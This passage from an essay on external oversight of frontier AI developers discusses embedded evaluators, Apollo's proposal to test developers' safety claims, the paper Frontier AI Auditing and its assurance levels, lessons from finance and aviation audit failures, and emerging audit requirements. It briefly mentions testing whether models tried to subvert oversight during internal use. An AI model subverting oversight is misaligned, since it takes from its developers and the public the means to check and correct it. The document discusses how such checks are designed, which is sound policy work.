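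Anthropic's terms for METR are clearly better. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people would struggle just to read the internal documents. He has a point, but six people can learn a lot from random samples if they can draw them from the complete logs. A greater weakness is that a developer chooses its evaluators and could decline to renew a voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

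Apollo proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claim that models have not tried to subvert oversight during internal use. This approach gives a small team a clear task, but the team may overlook a danger that the developer has made no claim about. Evaluators should therefore spend some of their time on questions they choose themselves.

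### Audits in the manner of finance or aviation

Audits would turn these arrangements into a regular duty with common standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a process in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Nobody yet knows how to achieve the highest, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

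The main argument for audits is that publishing everything would be dangerous and companies shouldn't check their own work. Financial auditors similarly read confidential accounts and publish an opinion that investors can use. An audit can also cover the whole company, including its security, internal use of its models and decision-making. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably gain influence or work if audits became common. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

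The comparison with finance is imperfect because a financial auditor can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, whereas an AI auditor would have to apply terms as vague as "meaningful" help. Aviation has numerical safety targets and a long record of accidents to learn from, while frontier models change every few months. An audit of GPT-6 Astra at its release would have been partly out of date within four weeks, when OpenAI added always-on agents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's findings should lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer holds.

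Audits have also failed in both industries. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. American regulators left much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron.

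Audits should be designed carefully to avoid these failures, but the failures are a weak argument for doing without audits. Financial statements would not be more reliable if nobody outside the company checked them. Waiting for perfect standards also seems wrong, since an auditor can already answer many factual questions, such as whether the classifiers run on every platform and whether the company completed the tests it promised.

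Six companies voluntarily accepted external auditors in the White House accord of September 2026, and Illinois law is set to require outside audits from 2028. According to CIO Dive, the Illinois bill requires much of the same oversight as California and Colorado, but adds third-party audits of model safety. The effect of audits will depend heavily on the standard auditors apply. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with vague rules will pass more easily than one with strict rules, and developers will have a reason to promise less.
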